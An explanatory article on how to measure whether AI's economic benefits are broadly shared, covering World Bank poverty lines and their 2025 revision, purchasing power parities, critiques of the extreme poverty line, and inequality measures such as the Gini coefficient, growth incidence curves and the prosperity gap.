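# How to measure whether AI's benefits are broadly shared across the world

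## What it would mean for AI's benefits to be broadly shared

Measuring whether the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) are broadly shared means finding out how much better off people are because of it, in different countries and at different income levels. Economists have measured parts of this for decades by counting the world's poor and comparing what money buys in different countries, but they did not design those statistics with AI in mind. AI companies also publish figures, but mostly about who uses their products.

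Promises to share AI's benefits are common. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, states in its Charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Charter's first principle is headed "Broadly distributed benefits". At the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund endorsed a declaration that AI will best fulfil its promise only when "its benefits are shared by humanity".

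The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that "access to AI tools alone does not produce equal benefit". The 40-member panel, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found that adoption in the global South was far behind that in the global North. It called distribution, meaning who captures the surplus from AI, the unresolved core question. In a statement released with the report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the benefits go to places that already have the institutions, skills and data to use the technology (United Nations, 2026).

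### What the promise could mean

OpenAI has changed what it promises about sharing AI's benefits. Fortune (2026) found that the mission statements in its 2016 and 2017 filings called for those benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that by the 2024 filing, the company had cut the mission to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity, without the word "evenly". That word refers to the size of different people's gains, whereas a technology can benefit all of humanity while giving most people very little.

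The New Delhi declaration also changed in the retelling, but in the opposite direction. India's state broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that the signatories wanted the benefits "equitably shared", but the word "equitably" does not appear in the declaration. Most of its text concerns affordable connectivity, access to AI resources and training, which the signatories intend to pursue through voluntary initiatives.

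Proposals for sharing AI's benefits also differ in what people are supposed to share. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which is a promise of access. They also want economic gains to be widely shared, which concerns income, but they offer each person an "opportunity for a meaningful share", which no income statistic could contradict. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), pointed to ownership in *Built to benefit everyone*, where he valued a nonprofit foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion. The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) focuses on whether AI closes or widens gaps in health and well-being. A household that never uses an AI system could also gain through prices, if AI made medicines or bus fares cheaper.

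Access to AI and its use can rise while some people's incomes fall. If everyone in a city starts using a free chatbot in the same year that the city's call centres close, access and use rise, but the former call-centre workers have less to live on.

"Benefit" also has to be defined by a comparison. A person's gain from AI is the difference between her living standard with AI and what it would have been without it, which nobody can observe. If a household lived on $3.00 per person per day last year and lives on $3.30 now, but would have reached $3.25 without AI, then AI accounts for five cents of the 30-cent rise. A household that fell from $3.00 to $2.90 may still have gained from AI, if it would otherwise have fallen to $2.80. A trend in living standards therefore shows little by itself about AI's effect. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, the number of people in extreme poverty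 fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, and most of that fall came before ChatGPT existed.

Even if people knew exactly how much everyone had gained from AI, they could disagree about whether the gains were broadly shared. Suppose three people would live on $2, $10 and $100 a day without AI, and consider three hypothetical outcomes.

| Outcome with AI | Poorest ($2 without AI) | Middle ($10 without AI) | Richest ($100 without AI) | Richest as a multiple of poorest (50 without AI) |
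|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-heavy growth | $2.02 | $10.50 | $120 | 59 |
| Squeezed middle | $2.20 | $9.50 | $101 | 46 |
| Loss at the top | $2.00 | $10.00 | $90 | 45 |

Under top-heavy growth, everyone gains, so AI benefits all of humanity, but the poorest person gets only two cents a day and the gap widens. That outcome fits OpenAI's 2024 sentence but not its 2016 wording. With a squeezed middle, the poorest person gains the most in proportion to what she has, and the richest ends up with 46 times as much as she does instead of 50. But the gap in dollars grows slightly, from $98.00 to $98.80, and the person in the middle is worse off than without AI. Loss at the top narrows the gap both as a ratio and in dollars, but nobody gains anything. Few people would call that sharing, which is a reason not to judge whether benefits are shared by an inequality figure alone.

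### From an AI system to a household

The United Nations panel describes a sequence from the technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes such as productivity and jobs. Judging who benefits requires following the sequence further, to households. Someone with access to an AI system uses it and saves time or gets a better service, which may raise output. Any extra output then reaches people as wages, lower prices, profits or public services.

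The sequence can fail at any point. According to the panel, a quarter of the world's population is offline, which rules out most kinds of access. Using AI does not guarantee a better result. The panel describes a 2025 field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye. In mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than students without AI, and students with a tutoring system built around hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, which a log of their sessions would not have recorded.

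Good results tend to depend on more than the software. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The panel credits AI, combined with an existing care network that ensured follow-up treatment, with saving the sight of thousands. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that importing AI tools is not enough for developing countries.

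Saved time also does not always lead to more output. A bookkeeper who finishes an hour early may take on another client or go home. She is better off either way, but only the extra client adds to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Across whole industries, productivity gains can take a long time to appear. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

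Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts have the most different implications for sharing in the last part of the path, from output to people. In one full-automation scenario that the panel cites, output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Labour's share of income drops from around 60 per cent towards zero once machines do more than about 80 per cent of tasks. GDP would be much higher, but most households would depend on whatever reached them through ownership, cheaper goods or the state. Money spent on AI may also leave the country. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent, so a firm elsewhere that pays for AI is often paying a foreign supplier.

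Different kinds of data cover different links.

| Link | Where the data come from | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internet coverage, price lists, lists of countries where a service is on sale | Whether anyone uses it |
| Use | Telemetry (usage records that software sends back to its maker), surveys of users | Whether the use did any good |
| Time saved or better service | Trials that compare people with and without an AI tool | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it raises incomes |
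| Output | National accounts | Who received the gain |
| Wages | Payroll records, labour surveys | What wages would have been without AI |
| Prices | Consumer price indices | The value of free services |
| Profits | Company accounts, tax records, share prices | Which households own the companies in the end |
| Public services | Budgets, school and clinic records | Whether AI caused the change |
| Household living standards | Household surveys | Whether AI caused the change |

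Statistics on AI use don't measure living standards. Household surveys do, but they don't identify what caused a family's spending to rise. Trials can link AI use to living standards, but researchers have mostly run them where they are easiest to run. The panel notes that economic studies of AI lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and warns that their results may not carry over to the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It wants governments to update their statistical systems and AI developers to give statisticians more access to data.

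### The basic measures

Most of what economists know about living standards in poor countries comes from household surveys, in which interviewers visit a nationally representative sample of households and ask about spending or income. Most low- and middle-income countries record consumption, which includes the food that a family grows for itself, while most high-income countries record income after tax. Poverty rates based on income tend to be higher because people can have no income, but everyone has to consume something. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) gives the example of a retired person living off savings, who may have no income and still consume a good deal. This difference has little effect on counts of extreme poverty, since almost all of the extremely poor live in countries with consumption surveys, but a comparison of a poor country with a rich one mixes the two measures.

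National accounts are the official statistics of a country's total output, income and spending. They include GDP and total household spending. Many governments produce these figures far more regularly than they run household surveys. But national accounts give only totals, so they don't show how income or spending is distributed among people.

To compare living standards across countries, statisticians need a common currency. Market exchange rates distort the comparison because haircuts and other services that aren't traded across borders cost much less in poor countries, so a dollar changed into local money buys more there than in the United States. The World Bank explains in its methodology handbook that market rates therefore overstate poverty in developing countries. It instead uses purchasing power parities (PPPs), conversion rates based on what the same basket of goods and services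 costs in each country. Amounts converted this way are in "international dollars", each of which buys about what one dollar buys in the United States.

A poverty line is a threshold of daily consumption or income, and the headcount rate is the share of people below it. In its March update, the World Bank (2026) estimated that 10.4 per cent of people worldwide were in extreme poverty in 2024. The headcount rate is easy to understand, but it changes only when someone crosses the line. If AI helped a farmer go from $1.50 a day to $2.50, a headcount at the current line of $3.00 would not change.

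### From a survey to a global poverty count

The World Bank's *Behind the numbers* describes five steps from a single household to the global figure. The example here follows an invented family of five through those steps.

An interviewer visits them in 2019 and records what they buy, eat and grow. Statisticians add this up, including the value of the home-grown food, and get 900,000 units of local currency for the year, or 493 units per person per day. Prices in the country rise by 10 per cent between 2019 and 2021, the year of the price data used for the current PPPs, so the figure becomes 542 units in 2021 prices. If the PPP is 200 units to the international dollar, each member of the family lives on $2.71 a day. (At a market exchange rate of 500 units to the dollar, the answer would have been $1.08.) This is below the line, so the Bank counts the family's members as extremely poor. As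 part of a sample, the family also represents many similar families that were not interviewed.

Repeating this for every household in the survey gives the distribution of living standards in one country in one year. The collection has more than 2,500 such distributions from 172 economies, according to the World Bank's *Data Updates* page. They cover different years, and some are several years old. To get a figure for 2024, the Bank takes each country's most recent survey and adjusts it for growth since then in GDP or household consumption, as recorded in the national accounts. An estimate made this way for a recent period that no survey covers yet is called a nowcast. For countries with no survey, the Bank predicts living standards from other characteristics that tend to go with poverty. It then adds up the number of people below the poverty line across all countries.

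The growth adjustment could hide who gains from AI. As Our World in Data explains, the Bank assumes that everyone's income in a country has grown at the same rate since the last survey. Suppose the national accounts show growth of 12 per cent per person since 2019. The invented family's $2.71 becomes $3.04, and its five members are counted as having left extreme poverty, although nobody has surveyed them again. If all of that growth came from AI and went to the owners of a few firms in the capital, the calculation would be the same, and the published figures would show the poor sharing fully in the gain until the next survey.

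The global count of people in extreme poverty also changes with each round of new data. *Behind the numbers* puts it at 831 million. For 2026, the World Bank's poverty page gives 811 million and the United Nations' *No poverty* page gives about 826 million. The Bank updates its database twice a year, according to its *Measuring Poverty*, so the two 2026 figures probably come from different editions. The 15 million gap between them roughly indicates how large an effect AI would need to have before anyone could detect it in the global total.

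## Where to set the poverty line

The number of people who count as poor depends on the poverty line as well as on the data. In June 2025, the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. Its estimate of the number of extremely poor people in 2022 then rose from 713 million to 838 million, according to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), though the 125 million people added were no poorer than before. Someone comparing counts from before and after the revision to see how the poor had fared since AI tools spread could easily mistake the revision for a real change in poverty.

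### From national lines to a global one

The World Bank starts from the poverty lines that governments set for their own countries, rather than working out for itself what a person needs. Statisticians in low-income countries typically price a basket of the foods that people there eat, then add an allowance for other needs such as clothing and shelter.

Governments set these lines in different ways, often with different amounts for different regions or household sizes. To make the lines comparable, the Bank infers each country's line from its official poverty rate. Our World in Data gives the example of Ethiopia, whose official rate was 23.5 per cent in 2015. In the Bank's figures for that year, the poorest 23.5 per cent of Ethiopians lived on $2.59 a day or less, so the Bank records Ethiopia's line as $2.59.

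By 2025, the Bank had 1,747 such lines from 163 countries, according to a World Bank blog post by three of its economists. For each country, it uses the line closest in time to the year of the price data, which is now 2021. It then groups the countries by income and takes the median line of each group. For the 23 low-income countries, the median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. The same procedure gave $4.20 for lower-middle-income countries (previously $3.65) and $8.30 for upper-middle-income countries (previously $6.85).

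When the median lies between two clusters of national poverty lines, a few governments can move it a long way by revising theirs. The lines of low-income countries run from about $1.50 to $5.00. In *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption*, the working paper behind the revision, Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues found clusters at around $2.00 and $3.40. They also found that other ways of combining the lines gave similar results. Burkina Faso's earlier line was $2.16, almost exactly the old international line.

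### Why the line and the count changed in 2025

Inflation accounts for 23 cents of the 85-cent rise. Prices in the United States rose by about 11 per cent between 2017 and 2021, so a line of $2.15 in 2017 prices is worth $2.38 in 2021 prices. Recorded incomes rose by the same 11 per cent when the Bank switched to 2021 prices, so this part of the rise did not change the number of people counted as poor.

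New price data raised the line a little more, because living costs in low-income countries turned out to be lower than statisticians had thought. This made both the incomes and the national poverty lines of those countries worth more in international dollars. Accounting only for inflation and the new prices, Foster and colleagues put the line at $2.46, which the Bank's factsheet rounds to about $2.50.

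The remaining 50 cents or so came mostly from new national lines. Several low-income countries, mainly in West Africa, had adopted more thorough household surveys, which recorded consumption that the old ones missed, such as food eaten outside the home. Their governments then raised their poverty lines to match. Togo's line rose from $2.17 to $3.51 and Mali's from $1.95 to $3.41, much more than the 11 per cent increase that inflation would explain.

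New surveys also changed the count. India's latest survey used a method that records more consumption, so fewer Indians were counted below any low poverty line. Our World in Data calculated what the 2024 count would have been if the Bank had adopted all the new data but raised its line only for inflation.

| Data and line | Line per day | People in extreme poverty in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Old surveys and 2017 prices, old line | $2.15 | 692 million |
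| New surveys and 2021 prices, line raised for inflation only | $2.38 | about 540 million |
| New surveys and 2021 prices, new line | $3.00 | 817 million |

Better data therefore lowered the count of people in extreme poverty by about 150 million, and the higher line raised it by about 277 million. The effects differed by region. In the 2022 figures, South Asia's count fell by 45 million while sub-Saharan Africa's rose by 111 million.

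The direction of the revision also depended on the line. The Bank's count of poor people in 2022 fell by 180 million at the lower-middle-income line but rose by 258 million at the upper-middle-income line. The revision also made past progress look faster, because the higher extreme line raised the estimated poverty rate for 1990 by six percentage points and the rate for 2022 by only one and a half. The estimated number of people who had escaped extreme poverty between those years rose from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion.

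The Bank's economists say the new line reflects better measurement of basic needs in the poorest countries, not a more ambitious standard. This is reasonable for a country whose survey and poverty line changed together. If a better survey records 30 per cent more consumption for everyone, and the government raises its line by 30 per cent, the national poverty rate stays the same. But applying the new international line to a country that still uses an old survey can overstate poverty. Suppose a woman there lives on $3.20 a day, but the survey misses the meals she buys from a street stall and records $2.70. The Bank now counts her as extremely poor, although a better survey would put her above the line.

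The World Bank's own commission, led by the economist Tony Atkinson, recommended leaving the line unchanged until 2030. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) points out that the Bank has changed it twice since. The Bank will probably change it again soon, because it updates its lines whenever new international price data come out, and the next set is due in 2027. A poverty trend covering the spread of AI would then span at least two changes of line. Researchers can still apply one line to all years, because the Bank recalculates past years with each change, still publishes a series in 2017 prices, and lets anyone enter their own poverty line on its website.

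### Whether the line measures need

The philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Sanjay Reddy have objected since the early 2000s that the Bank never specifies what a poor person must be able to buy. Instead, it takes a typical figure from national poverty lines and converts it using economy-wide prices, including those of many things the poor rarely buy. They argue that the resulting number has no stable basis in human needs. Christensen (2023), in *The price of poverty*, reported Reddy's objection after the Bank's previous revision, which set the line at $2.15.

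The World Bank has repeatedly changed how it sets the extreme poverty line. The original "dollar a day" came from six very poor countries whose national lines were all worth about that much in 1985 prices. *An End to Extreme Poverty?* (Kenny, 2024), a paper for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, describes the changes since. The Bank has used the median of the ten lowest lines in its sample, then the mean of the lines of 15 poor countries, and later the median for all low-income countries with data. Kenny took the national lines behind three of these versions, updated them to 2017 prices and tried both the mean and the median of each set. The resulting estimates of the share of the world's population in extreme poverty in 2022 ranged from 4.3 to 12.5 per cent.

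Regional estimates have changed even more. In 2001, the Bank's researchers estimated that 267 million people in East Asia were extremely poor in 1998. By 2023, the Bank's estimate for the same region and year was 822 million. Some of the increase came from new price data, but Kenny does not separate the causes.

National lines do not track needs very closely either. In Kenny's data, Madagascar and Sierra Leone had almost the same average income in 2021, at $500 and $510 per person a year, but their poverty lines were $1.64 and $3.24 a day. The lines already allow for differences in prices, so it is hard to believe that staying fed and sheltered costs twice as much in Sierra Leone as in Madagascar.

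Robert Allen, an economic historian, proposed in 2017 to price needs directly. He calculates the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements at local prices, then adds the cost of housing, clothing and fuel, with more for colder climates. According to Kenny, poverty figures from such baskets follow the Bank's fairly closely by region over the long run, although they show more poverty in Asia.

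A line built this way would respond differently from the Bank's if AI changed some prices and not others. In the invented country from the earlier example, where 200 units of local currency equal one international dollar, the $3.00 line is 600 units a day. Suppose Allen's basket costs 680 units there, including 500 for food. Someone living on 640 units is above the Bank's line but can't afford the basket. If AI then made transport and phone services cheaper while food prices rose by 10 per cent, and the two changes cancelled out in the general price index, the Bank's line would stay at 600 units but the basket would rise to 730.

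Somebody still has to decide what belongs in the basket, and people have disagreed about that for as long as poverty lines have existed. Kenny writes that Charles Booth, who surveyed London's poor in the 1880s, considered any family with less than 18 shillings a week poor. Poor relief for a family of five, meant only to prevent starvation, averaged nine shillings and fourpence. The same gap exists today between a diet that keeps people alive and one that keeps them healthy. Our World in Data (2026) notes that a healthy diet alone costs much more than $3.00 a day. Pricing a basket therefore doesn't produce a single correct line, but it lets everyone see what a person on the line can buy.

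### The case for a much higher line

Other critics think the main problem is that the line is too low. Lant Pritchett was a junior economist at the Bank when it first proposed the dollar line. He told VoxDev, a website on development economics, that he had objected at the time because millions of people above it were still poor by any reasonable standard.

In *Raising the bar*, a summary of their 2026 article in the *Journal of Development Economics*, Pritchett and Viarengo propose an additional global poverty line of at least $21.50 a day in 2017 prices. They look for the level at which people reach a decent material standard of living and an extra dollar adds little to their well-being. One of their methods, described in the Center for Global Development's *What Do We Want Out of Poverty Measures?* (2026), is to find the income at which one can be 90 per cent confident that a household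 has electricity, its own improved toilet and an improved source of drinking water, that none of its children is malnourished or has died before age five, and that all of them have finished primary school.

Moving from the old extreme line to $21.50 greatly raises measured poverty in most of the world. Indonesia's poverty rate goes from 2.8 to 97.5 per cent and Pakistan's from 4.8 to 99.5 per cent, while Denmark's goes from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. Pritchett and Viarengo worry that governments and donors will treat poverty in countries like Indonesia as largely solved. They also argue that a low line favours programmes targeted at the very poorest over economic growth that would help nearly everyone.

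The paper that uses a $21.50 poverty line wrongly describes the World Bank's June 2025 lines as inflation updates that leave the real standard unchanged. The Bank's factsheet contradicts this. Adjusted for US inflation to 2021, $21.50 becomes about $24, which is eight times the new extreme poverty line, whereas the original figure was ten times the old one.

Our World in Data's *Global poverty in an unequal world* (2021) had already suggested $30 a day, based on what people in rich countries consider poor. Its author, Max Roser, calculated that the usual European standard, 60 per cent of a country's median income, came to between $25 and $38 a day in most of Europe's richer countries. A 2015 government survey asked Germans below what income a person was poor, and the average answer was equivalent to about $38 a day. Roser wanted the $30 line used alongside the existing extreme poverty line,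 then $1.90. He also saw a case for an extra line below $1.90, because the incomes of the very poorest had hardly risen in decades and counting the people under $1.90 could not show this.

The World Bank has already made the upper-middle-income poverty line a second headline measure. *A higher standard of poverty in a changing world*, by four of its staff, explains why. Nearly six in ten people lived in low-income countries in 1990, but only 9 per cent do now. The paper counts a healthy diet, good sanitation and internet connectivity among basic needs at the higher line, so someone can be above the extreme poverty line and still lack the connection that most AI services require.

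Kenny (2024) questions whether to keep the extreme poverty line, though he thinks abandoning poverty lines altogether would be a mistake. One of his reasons is that people on the same income can live very differently. Among city dwellers living on less than about $2 a day in the 1990s, 1 per cent in Tanzania owned a television, compared with 70 per cent in Panama. The child death rate at a given level of poverty has also roughly halved since 1990, because of changes that spending surveys don't record. He would either hold the line fixed in real terms or replace it with a direct measure of deprivations, such as a lack of electricity, schooling or clean water. A direct measure would capture the benefit of an AI tool that helped a clinic save children's lives without raising anyone's income.

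### The World Bank's reply

Three World Bank economists answered these critics in August 2026 in *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*. They accept that any line is partly arbitrary and don't defend the exact figure of $3.00, but they argue that the world needs some line that looks extremely low to people in rich countries. To make the line less abstract, they calculate that a household of six, the typical size among the extremely poor, is on it if the household consumes $675 worth of goods a month in 2026 prices.

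They give three reasons for keeping it:

- Ending extreme poverty is still very ambitious. About 826 million people live below the line, and dozens of countries have rates above 40 per cent. At the typical historical pace, those countries would need at least three generations to reach 3 per cent, and the poorest are now progressing more slowly than that.
- A low line directs attention to the people in greatest need. A line of $30 would at the margin shift attention towards countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, which have the largest shares of people just below it. At $45, the countries would be ones like Czechia and Poland. Low-income countries already get a hundredth of the media attention that high-income countries get, and the incomes of the poorest tenth of humanity have grown by only 0.1 per cent a year over the past decade.
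- The line reflects how the poorest countries themselves define poverty.

Ending extreme poverty is an ambitious goal, mainly because growth in the poorest countries is slow and nobody has agreed to pay for it, but it would cost little compared with the world's income. Karlan, Blumenstock and Youssoufou (2026) put the cost at 0.3 per cent of global GDP. Kenny roughly estimated that giving 700 million people $2.15 a day each would cost 0.4 per cent, and calculated that the same policy would have cost 3 per cent in 1990.

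The point about Slovakia and Hungary is a good argument against replacing the low line with a high one. With a $30 line alone, raising a Hungarian from $29 to $31 would reduce world poverty, but raising a Malawian from $1 to $2 would not. However, Roser, Pritchett and Viarengo all want to add a high line and keep the low one, as the Bank's economists acknowledge early in their reply. The Bank's economists also test lines of $30 and $45, which are ten and fifteen times the current extreme line. Pritchett and Viarengo's own line is nearer $24 in today's units, and the countries at the margin of that line would probably be somewhat poorer. The same objection also applies to the Bank's $3.00 line, which rewards moving people from $2.90 to $3.10 over helping those on $1.

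It is also unclear how much the poverty line affects where attention, or at least money, goes. Kenny found that, after accounting for average income, countries with higher poverty rates did not receive more aid per person. Donors mostly go by average national income. He still agrees with the Bank about what using a rich country's poverty line would do to aid, and calls such a line "a fairly useless tool" for deciding where to spend aid. About 90 per cent of people in China live below the Danish line, so donors who used it to choose recipients would target China.

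Basing the poverty line on the views of the poorest countries means that researchers in rich countries don't choose the standard. But it also ties the line to the survey methods of a couple of dozen governments, most of which represent only a small share of the world's poor. According to the World Bank, more of the extremely poor live in middle-income countries than in low-income ones.

The Bank's case for keeping a low poverty line is persuasive, but so is its critics' case against relying on it alone. Neither side has an answer to Pogge and Reddy's objection to how prices are converted between countries, because the $3.00, $21.50 and $30 lines all depend on that conversion.

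### What different lines would show about AI

The latest figures show how many people's gains each line would leave out. The World Bank (2026) projects an extreme poverty rate of 9.8 per cent for 2026, and Our World in Data puts around 80 per cent of the world below $30 a day. *World Bank's cure for poverty* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, puts 3.7 billion people below the intermediate line of $8.30 a day. The site is openly partisan, but its number is close to the Bank's estimate of 3.8 billion for 2022. Together, these figures divide the world's population approximately as follows.

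| Living standard per person per day | People in 2026 | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Below $3.00 | 0.8 billion | 10% |
| $3.00 to $8.30 | 2.9 billion | 35% |
| $8.30 to $30 | 2.9 billion | 35% |
| Above $30 | 1.7 billion | 20% |

A measure that uses only the $3.00 line misses gains to anyone in the lower three rows of the table. South Asia is the clearest case, with fewer than 2 per cent of its people below $3.00 and more than 80 per cent living on between $3 and $10. If AI doubled the living standard of every household in the region, the extreme poverty rate could fall by two percentage points at most. The same doubling would reduce the rate far more in sub-Saharan Africa, where it is 43 per cent.

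A higher line includes more people but has the opposite risk: the number below it can fall while the poorest get nothing. Suppose four people would live on $1.20, $2.90, $9.00 and $29.00 a day without AI, and AI benefits only one of them in each case below.

| AI-driven gain | Poor at $3.00 | Poor at $8.30 | Poor at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $1.20 becomes $2.40 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $2.90 becomes $3.10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
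| $9.00 becomes $27.00 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $29.00 becomes $31.00 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Doubling the poorest person's living standard or tripling that of the person on $9.00 changes none of the counts. A gain of 20 cents for the person on $2.90 halves extreme poverty. A gain of $2 for the person on $29.00 cuts poverty at the $30 line by a quarter, and a company could accurately report this as a success even though the two poorest people gained nothing. Using all three lines makes it harder to choose a flattering one, but the counts still omit the two largest proportional gains in the table. Recording those gains requires a measure of how far people are below a line, such as the Bank's prosperity gap.

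Many gains among the extremely poor are likely to be too small to lift them over a poverty line. Their average consumption in 2026 is $1.95 a day, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, so someone at that average would need 54 per cent more to reach the $3.00 line. Few of the benefits proposed for poor farmers, such as better advice on planting or pests, would plausibly raise consumption by half within a few years.

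The average consumption of people below the line can also mislead, because people who gain enough to cross the line drop out of the average. If AI lifted everyone living on between $2.50 and $3.00 a day out of extreme poverty and did nothing for anyone else, the average among those left would fall. The Bank reports that average consumption below the line has risen by only 10 per cent since 1990, while consumption per person worldwide has risen by about 70 per cent. Its finding that the poorest tenth of humanity has gained almost nothing in a decade is stronger evidence than the 10 per cent figure, because that group always contains the same share of the world's people.

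AI could also move the line itself. Kenny calculated what would happen if low-income countries grew by about 4 per cent a year and kept their national lines unchanged. After roughly twenty years, as countries left the low-income group, the median national line among those remaining would drop from $2.14 to $1.64 in 2017 prices, and recorded poverty would collapse. A little later, only Burundi would remain, and the median would return to $2.14, Burundi's own line. Once Burundi left too, no countries would remain from which to calculate a line. Kenny made this calculation before the 2025 revision, and real growth would be less even. But if AI sped up growth in poor countries, they would leave the group sooner, and if their governments responded by raising their national lines, the international line could rise and hide some of the gain.

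## Relative gains, absolute gains and the choice of summary number

Economists also use measures that count everyone's income, including gains that lift nobody above a poverty line. These measures can give different results for how widely the same gain was shared, because each weights people differently.

Suppose the world consisted of five equally large groups that, without AI, would live on $2, $5, $10, $29 and $100 per person per day, and that AI adds to each of these amounts.

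| Without AI | AI-driven gain | With AI | Gain as a percentage | Share of the money gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.20 | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| $5.00 | $0.40 | $5.40 | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| $10.00 | $0.70 | $10.70 | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| $29.00 | $1.80 | $30.80 | 6.2% | 22.2% |
| $100.00 | $5.00 | $105.00 | 5.0% | 61.7% |

As a percentage of income, the poorest group gains twice as much as the richest. In dollars, the richest group gains 25 times as much as the poorest and receives about 62 per cent of the total gain. Both comparisons are accurate, so an AI company could quote the first and its critics the second.

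The poverty rate stays at 20 per cent with a line of $3.00 and at 40 per cent with a line of $8.30. With a line of $30, it falls from 80 to 60 per cent, because the group on $29 rises above the line. Someone who looked only at poverty rates would conclude that AI had helped nobody except people who were already fairly well off.

### The Gini coefficient

The most common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has everything. To calculate it, take the difference in income between two people drawn at random, average this over all possible draws, and divide by twice the average income:

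G = Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here y is a person's income, n is the number of people, μ is their average income, and the sum counts every pair of people twice, once in each order.

In the example without AI, average income is $29.20 a day, and the incomes of two people drawn at random differ by $35.20 on average. The Gini is that difference divided by twice the average income, or 35.20 / 58.40 = 0.603. With AI, the average difference grows to $36.96 and average income to $30.82, so the Gini falls to 0.600. This fall is about as large as if everyone had paid half a per cent of their income into a common pool and taken out equal shares.

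The absolute Gini is half the average income difference between two people, without the division by average income. AI raises it from $17.60 to $18.48, making the world 5 per cent more unequal by this measure.

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued in 1976 that choosing between relative and absolute measures is an ethical decision. A relative measure stays the same when all incomes rise by the same percentage, and an absolute one when they all rise by the same amount of money. His example was the settlement that ended the French general strike of 1968. As he told it, everyone's pay rose by the same percentage, and radicals felt cheated because executives gained far more money than labourers. He called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist", and looked for "centrist" measures in between.

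Relative measures have a practical advantage, since the result is the same in dollars or rupees. An absolute measure also sets a standard that growth almost never meets. To match the richest group's $5.00, the poorest group in the example would have to gain 250 per cent. But how much more a family can buy depends on the amount it gains. The poorest person gains $73 a year and the richest $1,825, a difference that a falling relative Gini does not show. The dollar figures are at least as relevant to a claim that people share AI's benefits, because that claim is about who receives the gain as well as whether the poor are catching up.

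The Gini also weights people by their rank, which is a less obvious judgement. Moving a dollar from each person on $100 to each person on $29 lowers the Gini by exactly as much as moving a dollar from each person on $5 to each person on $2, though most people would consider the transfer to those on $2 more valuable.

Other indices give more weight to one end of the distribution, which can change whether measured inequality rises or falls. Lakner and Milanovic (2016), in *Global Income Distribution*, combined 565 national household surveys to estimate inequality among all the world's people between 1988 and 2008. The global Gini fell slightly, from 0.722 to 0.705. An index sensitive to low incomes fell by 10 per cent, while one sensitive to high incomes rose by 16 per cent.

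### The growth incidence curve

A growth incidence curve shows the whole distribution instead of reducing it to one number. To draw it, rank everyone from poorest to richest before and after the change, and compare the incomes at each position p:

g(p) = y₁(p) / y₀(p) − 1

In this formula, y₀ is the income at that position before the change and y₁ is the income afterwards. For the five groups, the curve falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, so growth favours the poor in relative terms. A curve of the dollar gains would rise from $0.20 to $5.00.

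The curve leaves most of the judgement to the reader, but it can hide differences within each group. It would look the same if all of the richest group's gain went to a tenth of its members, giving them $50 a day each and the other nine tenths nothing.

Reducing the curve to a single growth rate requires choosing how much weight to give each group. Average income in the example grows by 5.5 per cent. In that calculation, the richest group has 68 per cent of the weight because it starts with 68 per cent of the income. If each group's percentage growth counts equally, the average is 7.2 per cent.

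### The prosperity gap

For years, the World Bank tracked shared prosperity by how fast the average income of the poorest 40 per cent grew in each country. In the example, the two poorest groups gain 60 cents between them and their average income rises by 8.6 per cent, but the average would have risen just as much if the group on $5 had received all 60 cents. The World Bank now considers both this measure and the Gini to be only partial measures of shared prosperity.

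In *A New Distribution Sensitive Index for Measuring Welfare, Poverty, and Inequality*, Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2023) proposed a replacement that would be easy to explain. Economists had invented many measures that give extra weight to the poor, but few people used them. A search of an economics research database found 40,832 documents that mentioned the poverty rate or headcount and 744 that mentioned the Atkinson index, the best-known alternative.

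Their measure, the prosperity gap, is the average factor by which incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a fixed standard z:

W = (1/n) Σ z / yᵢ

The original standard was $25 a day in 2017 prices, which the World Bank says is close to a typical person's income in a country that has just reached high-income status. Adjusted for US inflation, this is about $28 in 2021 prices, the standard used here. Without AI, the five groups would need to multiply their incomes by 14, 5.6, 2.8, 0.97 and 0.28 to reach $28, an average factor of 4.73. With AI, the average falls to 4.34. The poorest group receives 2.5 per cent of the money but accounts for 66 per cent of this improvement, while the richest group accounts for less than 1 per cent.

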